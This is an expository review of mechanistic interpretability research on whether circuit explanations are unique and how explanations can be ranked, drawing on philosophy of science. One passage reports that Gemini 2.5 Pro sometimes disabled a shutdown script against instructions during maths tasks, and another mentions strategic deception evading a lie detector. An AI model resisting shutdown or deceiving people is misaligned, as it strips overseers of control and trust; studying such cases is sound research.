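
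Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ask whether circuits that look different also work differently. They studied five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, on a simple copying task. The model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and has to predict D. They changed only how common the words were, using four ranges of frequency and a mixture. They took three samples of words for each of these five conditions and extracted 75 circuits across the five models.

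They measured overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number in either. The average ranged from about 0.37 in the largest model to 0.79 in the smallest. Circuits for rare words differed from circuits for common words only slightly more than two circuits for equally common words differed from each other.

The differences had almost no effect on what the circuits did:

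- Some connections appeared only in the circuits for one condition. Adding them to the core that all five conditions shared improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81 to 97 per cent as much as in their own.
- In every model but the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three conditions were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.
- When the researchers swapped activations between rare-word and common-word inputs, the output followed the swap at least 94 per cent of the time, again in every model but the smallest.

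These tests might not have been able to detect a real difference, so the researchers checked by training small networks to follow one of two rules, depending on the first symbol. One rule was to copy from the sequence, and the other was to answer from a memorised table. In six networks, they confirmed separately that the rules relied on different parts. In those networks, the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

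The search method probably produces much of the variety. It goes through the connections and removes each one it can without changing the output much. Suppose two roads lead to a village, and a council closes any road the village can do without. It can close either road but must then keep the other, and a small difference in traffic might decide which. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish this effect from simple instability in the search and from real duplication inside the model. Their results are consistent with duplication but don't establish it.

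### Are the circuits interchangeable?

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would file the same account. The study applied 15,840 combinations of published settings to GPT-2 and the name task. These included how to score a circuit and how to disable the rest of the model. Of the combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers were mainly responsible and how many components were involved.

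Two combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, 41.1 per cent of the total, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common attributed it to late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared no more than about 4 per cent of their connections.

Much of this variation came from size, since the circuits had from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, they differed 27 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent for random circuits. The statements about layers also conflict less than they seem to. Most of a circuit with 10,000 connections could be in the early layers while its ten most important connections are in late ones. An analyst who has to name one location for the behaviour will then give different answers for circuits of different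 sizes, though both descriptions are true.

Mahale replies to Bayat Makou and colleagues that these circuits are not interchangeable. Pairs of circuits agreed about 60 per cent of the time on whether a sentence came out right or wrong. Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The two studies compared different sorts of circuit, so their results don't really conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, and in every model above the smallest, each circuit kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. Mahale changed the method, and the circuits' average accuracy ranged from 51 per cent at some sizes to 95 per cent at others. Choosing between the two names at random would get about half the sentences right. If two circuits do no better than that, it isn't surprising that they succeed on different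 sentences, and it doesn't show that GPT-2 has two mechanisms.

Two circuits that both work well can also have a low kappa. If each gets 95 per cent of sentences right and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5 per cent of sentences, but kappa will be zero. Agreement among Mahale's circuits reached 92 per cent at the sizes where they were most accurate. In the Pythia models except the smallest, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of cases. So the low kappa mainly shows that Mahale's circuits make different mistakes, some of which may come from removing most of the model.

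Mahale's result refutes the idea that all defensible methods lead to equivalent circuits. So a regulator can't assume that a circuit describes the model well just because a published method produced it.

### Twelve neurons and the Lion King

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by the company Goodfire. A language model correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about who killed the father of the main character in *The Lion King*. When the researchers removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the main character. This shows that the 18 neurons matter, but not that all of them are needed or that no other neurons could play the same role.

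Yavuz put similar two-step questions to three models that are small by current standards, with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with the ones they had when the model was given only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

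In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it strongly preferred it. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming, but it makes sense. Suppose a committee has passed a motion, and 12 of its supporters could be persuaded to change sides. If four of them are needed to defeat the motion, three separate groups could each do it. If eight are needed, any two such groups must share at least four members. So the number of separate groups depends partly on how close the vote was.

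In an earlier experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to help a smaller model name capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The neurons evidently mattered, but there was no sign that they held information about any particular capital.

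### Weak tests and redundant networks

If a detective knows only that a burglar wore size 9 shoes, thousands of people fit the evidence. Nearly all of them are innocent, and fingerprints could rule them out. But if there were two burglars, better evidence would implicate both, and a full account of the burglary would include both.

Several explanations of one network can pass the same test because the test is too weak or because the network really has more than one route to the same output. Sutter and colleagues' random networks and some interpretations of the exclusive-or circuit pass because the test is too weak, and stricter tests would reject them. If a model really has two routes, stricter tests would confirm both.

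Neither situation is evidence for pluralism about standards. The roughly 45,500 explanations that Méloux and colleagues found by starting from circuits all passed the same test. Yavuz's capital-city neurons pass the random-neuron test and fail the comparison with other capitals. It would be strange to say that they hold the capital's name by the standard of the random-neuron test, because that test can't show what a neuron holds. The comparison with other capitals can at least help show it.

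Two explanations are harder to judge if no possible test could separate them. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions but, in their view, posit different underlying entities. Two explanations of a network that agreed on the result of every intervention might be one explanation in two notations, like "both" and "not both" with on and off reversed. Or one of them might be wrong in a way that nobody could discover. In either case, neither explanation would be correct by one standard and incorrect by another.

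Méloux and colleagues doubt that always preferring the simplest circuit would settle the matter, since it seems arbitrary to dismiss a completely different explanation because it involves one more unit. They also consider giving up on uniqueness and asking only that an explanation let us predict or control the network. Many explanations might then be acceptable under a single rule.

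## Can explanations be ranked objectively once the purpose is fixed?

Even if thousands of explanations of a network pass some test, one may still be the best for a particular purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a way to make this idea exact. The title comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations in the photographs. The analysis checked so many places that some were bound to match by luck. Methods for explaining neural networks can fail similarly, since many also find explanations of networks with random weights.

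On this proposal, anyone who wants to explain a network must first specify a *task*, which has three parts:

- the questions an explanation has to answer, with a weight for each
- the forms an explanation may take, such as circuits or linear formulas
- a measure of error, which tells us how far a predicted answer is from the true one

The questions may be about ordinary behaviour or about what the network would do if we changed something inside it. We can find the true answers by running the network and intervening on it. The *risk* of an explanation e is its average error over the questions:

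L(e) = Σ μ(q) × D(true answer to q, answer that e predicts).

Here μ(q) is the weight of question q, the weights add up to 1, and D is the measure of error. The best explanation is the one with the lowest risk. The task is *identifiable* if only one permitted explanation has the lowest risk, apart from differences we agreed in advance to ignore, such as how we number the units.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a network has no single correct explanation because people have different purposes. But once all three parts of the task are fixed, finding the best explanation becomes an "objective inference problem". The network then determines which explanation has the lowest risk, regardless of what anyone hoped to find.

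### Two routes to the same output

An example adapted from one in the same paper uses a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two units each copy the input and pass it on, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is on. Someone might say that the signal goes through unit 1, that it goes through unit 2, or that either unit is enough. We can test each account on four questions, weight the questions equally, and count each wrong answer as an error of 1.

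| Question | True output | "Through unit 1" | "Through unit 2" | "Either is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input is 1, unit 1 switched off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input is 1, unit 2 switched off | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Risk | | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

If we asked only the first two questions, all three accounts would have a risk of zero, and the task would not be identifiable. A preference for simplicity wouldn't help, because the two accounts that mention a single unit are mirror images and therefore equally simple. It would also exclude the only account that gets all four answers right. Asking fewer questions wouldn't help either, because when some permitted explanation makes no mistakes, removing questions cannot reduce the number of explanations that tie with it.

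"Either is enough" ranks first under any weighting of the four questions because it is right on all of them. The weights matter when every permitted explanation is wrong on at least one question. Suppose a researcher permits only explanations that name a single unit, and gives the question about switching off unit 1 a weight of 0.1 and the question about switching off unit 2 a weight of 0.4. "Through unit 1" then has a risk of 0.1 and "through unit 2" a risk of 0.4, so the first is objectively the better explanation for this task. If the two weights were swapped, the second would be better.

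*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* admits that people can rig a task in this way. It asks only that they report the lowest risk they achieved and the choices they made, so that readers can recognise a restriction on the permitted explanations as an assumption and not a finding. In the rigged example the lowest risk is 0.1, a sign that none of the permitted explanations is quite right. Explanations of large networks nearly always simplify and therefore make some mistakes, so the choice of weights will often matter.

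### Virtues that disagree

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) rank explanations by their *virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They collect these from several philosophical traditions and give formulas for most. *Accuracy* is the probability the explanation assigns to the observed data. *Simplicity* has at least three measures: the number of entities the explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to state it, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it.

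*Unification* is an explanation's ability to connect observations. Suppose two lamps go out on the same night. If they share a circuit that fails one night in a hundred, the probability that both go out is 1 in 100. If each bulb fails independently one night in a hundred, the probability is 1 in 10,000. Both explanations give each lamp the same chance of going out, but the shared circuit makes it a hundred times more likely that both do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure unification by the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the data we might have observed.

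An explanation is *hard to vary* if small changes to it make it worse. They score an explanation by

log(accuracy) − complexity

and call it hard to vary if no small edit would give it a better score. The intuitive idea is a little stricter. The story that Zeus causes thunder seems easy to vary because we could replace Zeus with Thor and lose nothing, although we would gain nothing either.

Two virtues can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose one explanation of a network takes 20 bits to state and gives each output we have observed a probability of 1/2. Another takes 60 bits and gives each of those outputs a probability of 1. The first is simpler and the second more accurate. We could choose between them using the score above, with logarithms to base 2. After 10 outputs the first explanation scores −10 − 20 = −30 and the second 0 − 60 = −60, so we would choose the first.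 After 100 outputs the scores are −120 and −60, so we would choose the second.

This is a sensible way to trade simplicity against accuracy, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the score only to compare an explanation with its close variants. Two very different explanations could both be hard to vary, even if their scores differ, because each only has to score better than its own variants. When virtues conflict, they recommend looking for the best compromise among explanations that we can't improve in one respect without making them worse in another. Both explanations in the example meet that condition, so we would still have to choose between them.

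The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described the same difficulty in the 1970s in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. Scientists agree that a good theory is accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful, but these criteria can favour different theories. Copernicus's astronomy, with the sun at the centre, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It was inconsistent with the accepted physics, which relied on a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and pumps work. It was simpler in that it needed one circle per planet instead of two to explain the broad features of the planets' motion, but predicting a planet's position took just as much calculation.

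Even accuracy alone may not determine which explanation is better. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which chemists had hardly tried to do with the older phlogiston theory. The phlogiston theory accounted for the fact that metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. Chemists therefore had to decide which of these facts was more important to get right, and fixing the task would have resolved their disagreement only by favoring one side.

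Kuhn concluded that there are many reasonable ways to weigh the criteria and no uniquely correct one. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that there might be no reasonable way at all. He treats each criterion as a voter. Suppose accuracy ranks three explanations in the order A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and unification ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three criteria rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so majority voting produces a cycle instead of an overall ranking.

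The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules have defects too. When there are at least three options, no rule that uses only rankings can do all of the following:

- produce a result for every possible set of rankings
- prefer one option to another whenever all the voters do
- avoid giving a single voter the final say
- compare two options only by how the voters rank those two

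Okasha thinks the most promising escape is to use more information than rankings contain, such as how much more accurate one theory is than another.

Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes that scientists grade each theory on each criterion. He imagines an astronomer around 1600 who grades Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories both Good for accuracy. For consistency, Ptolemy gets Good and Copernicus gets Bad, and for simplicity, Ptolemy gets Fair and Copernicus gets Very Good. The rule first compares the middle grades, which are both Good, and then favours Ptolemy, whose other grades are closer together. But if simplicity counts double, Copernicus wins.

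Infinitely many rules satisfy the first eight conditions that Boyer-Kassem sets. Only this rule also satisfies the ninth, which limits the effect of mistaken grades when the criteria conflict. So there may be one best rule for combining grades, but the astronomer still has to decide how much simplicity should count.

### Proofs and thresholds

Another way to rank explanations is to turn them into mathematical proofs about the network. Wu and colleagues did this to compare the rival accounts of the card-shuffling networks. They took the method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by attending far more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. When a number goes up by one, the attention it gets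 more than triples.

Running such a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves how accurate it is, without requiring any understanding of how it works. This takes about 140 trillion operations and shows that the networks are right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. Gross and colleagues used their explanation to avoid checking most of the inputs. One proof, which deals with different parts of the network separately, needed only about 34 million operations and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3 per cent. Another, which made fuller use of the explanation, needed about 2 million operations but guaranteed only 70.2 per cent.

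An explanation is clearly better if it leads to a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length. For example, the guarantee of 70.2 per cent falls to 34.9 per cent in a proof of about the same length that doesn't use the fact that some parts of the calculation hardly vary. The account by Wu and colleagues also gave stronger guarantees than its rivals, from proofs that took about a third as long as checking every input. But the method doesn't determine whether 95.3 per cent after 34 million operations is better than 70.2 per cent after 2 million.

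Wu and colleagues admitted that a weak guarantee may come from pessimistic assumptions in the proof rather than a mistake in the explanation. In a real network many small errors may cancel out, but unless we can explain why, the proof must allow for them all adding up. In one attempt by Gross and colleagues, the limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly because these proofs account for both accuracy and simplicity, but note that nobody knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

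We also have to decide what to prove. Gross and colleagues chose to prove how accurate the network is on sequences picked at random. Explaining the network's rare mistakes would barely strengthen that guarantee, though it might be what a user needs.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) suggests a simple way to settle conflicts between faithfulness and simplicity. The user sets a minimum level of faithfulness, and the best explanation is the least complex one that reaches it. Under the same rule, someone choosing between the two proofs should use the longer one if they need a guarantee of at least 90 per cent, and the shorter one if 60 per cent is enough.

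This gives a definite answer for each threshold, but the user has to choose it. Gauderis and colleagues also concede that an explanation's complexity depends on its recipient's goals, prior beliefs and abilities. To compare explanations automatically, they replace this complexity with a measure based on the model's structure.

### Usefulness as the test

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team prefer to ask whether research helps with a concrete task. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. They reduced the error in these rewritings, but couldn't tell what the smaller remaining error meant for anyone who wanted to use them.

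They learned more by trying to use the features in a classifier. They had expected a classifier built from a few features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but on the whole it didn't. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but that researchers were investing too much in them.

In another case, the team investigated an alarming behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they gave it a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished them, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, not that it was trying to preserve itself. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

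This explanation wouldn't count as mechanistic interpretability under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions, since it came from reading what the model wrote. It does well on Woodward's test, because changing the instructions changed the behaviour. It is also useful, since developers can act on it by writing clearer instructions. So the useful explanation also seems to be the correct one here.

An explanation method can do well on a task without achieving the purpose behind it, because the tasks are usually stand-ins for something more important. The DeepMind team imagines a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the team's approach, warns that the harder researchers work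 on a stand-in, the further it is likely to drift from the real goal. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways the stand-in and the goal could diverge, and to replace the stand-in when they do.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also allows the task to be using an explanation to make a prediction, then checking the prediction. On that reading, usefulness is much the same as low risk on a chosen set of questions. If "useful" means something broader, such as making users feel confident, a false explanation could be the most useful one.

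### Can the purpose be wrong?

Each of these ways of ranking explanations requires people to choose the questions, the weights, the threshold or the task. A patient, an engineer and a regulator may want to know different things about the same model. Their purposes may be trivial or selfish, but no experiment on the model could show that they are false.

However, people can choose the wrong task for their purpose. Suppose an engineer wants to know which of the two units in the tiny network could fail without harm. If the engineer asks only about ordinary behaviour, the explanation "through unit 1" will tie for first place, and anyone who picks it will wrongly conclude that the network can't do without unit 1. The engineer needed to ask what happens when each unit is switched off. Choosing the other task was a mistake given the engineer's own purpose, regardless of what anyone else considers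 a good explanation.

Researchers make similar mistakes when they measure one thing and draw a conclusion about another. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports probes that used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to judge whether film reviews were favourable. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Their success shows that we can tell from the activations whether a review is favourable, but not that training taught BERT to represent this, which is what people usually want to know.

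The form of the explanation can be wrong too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should treat their choice of neurons, circuits or larger patterns as a hypothesis that evidence can overturn. One of their examples is much like the tiny network but comes from real experiments on mice. When a mouse is preparing to move, activity in a motor area on each side of its brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the pattern didn't recover before the mouse was due to move. Either side could apparently keep the plan going and restore it in the other, which a mechanism on one side only could not explain.

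Switching off part of a system can mislead researchers about what that part does. Hu and colleagues describe a region of the zebra finch's brain that seems essential for song when researchers silence it suddenly, because this disrupts the bird's singing at once. But if they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers. Sudden silencing also upsets the regions that receive signals from the silenced one, so the first experiment would mislead someone who wanted to know what the region itself contributes, even if they measured the effects accurately.

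A more worrying problem is that the person who chooses the task may have an interest in the result. A company could explain its model using only questions that its favourite explanation answers well. The formal definition of a task even allows the company to choose a measure of error that is zero whatever the explanation predicts. Van Fraassen's theory had a similar gap, since it put no limit on what could count as relevant. An error measure that is always zero is easy to detect if the company reports its choices, because every explanation ties for first place. Subtler choices are harder to spot, which is a good reason for regulators and courts to set some of the questions themselves.

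The truth of an explanation does not depend on the task, even when its rank does. "The signal goes through unit 1" ties for first when we ask two questions and ranks lower when we ask four. If it means that the network needs unit 1, it is false in both cases, but the first two questions don't reveal the mistake. If it means only that unit 1 would be enough by itself, it is true in both cases, and it ranks lower on the four questions because it leaves out unit 2.
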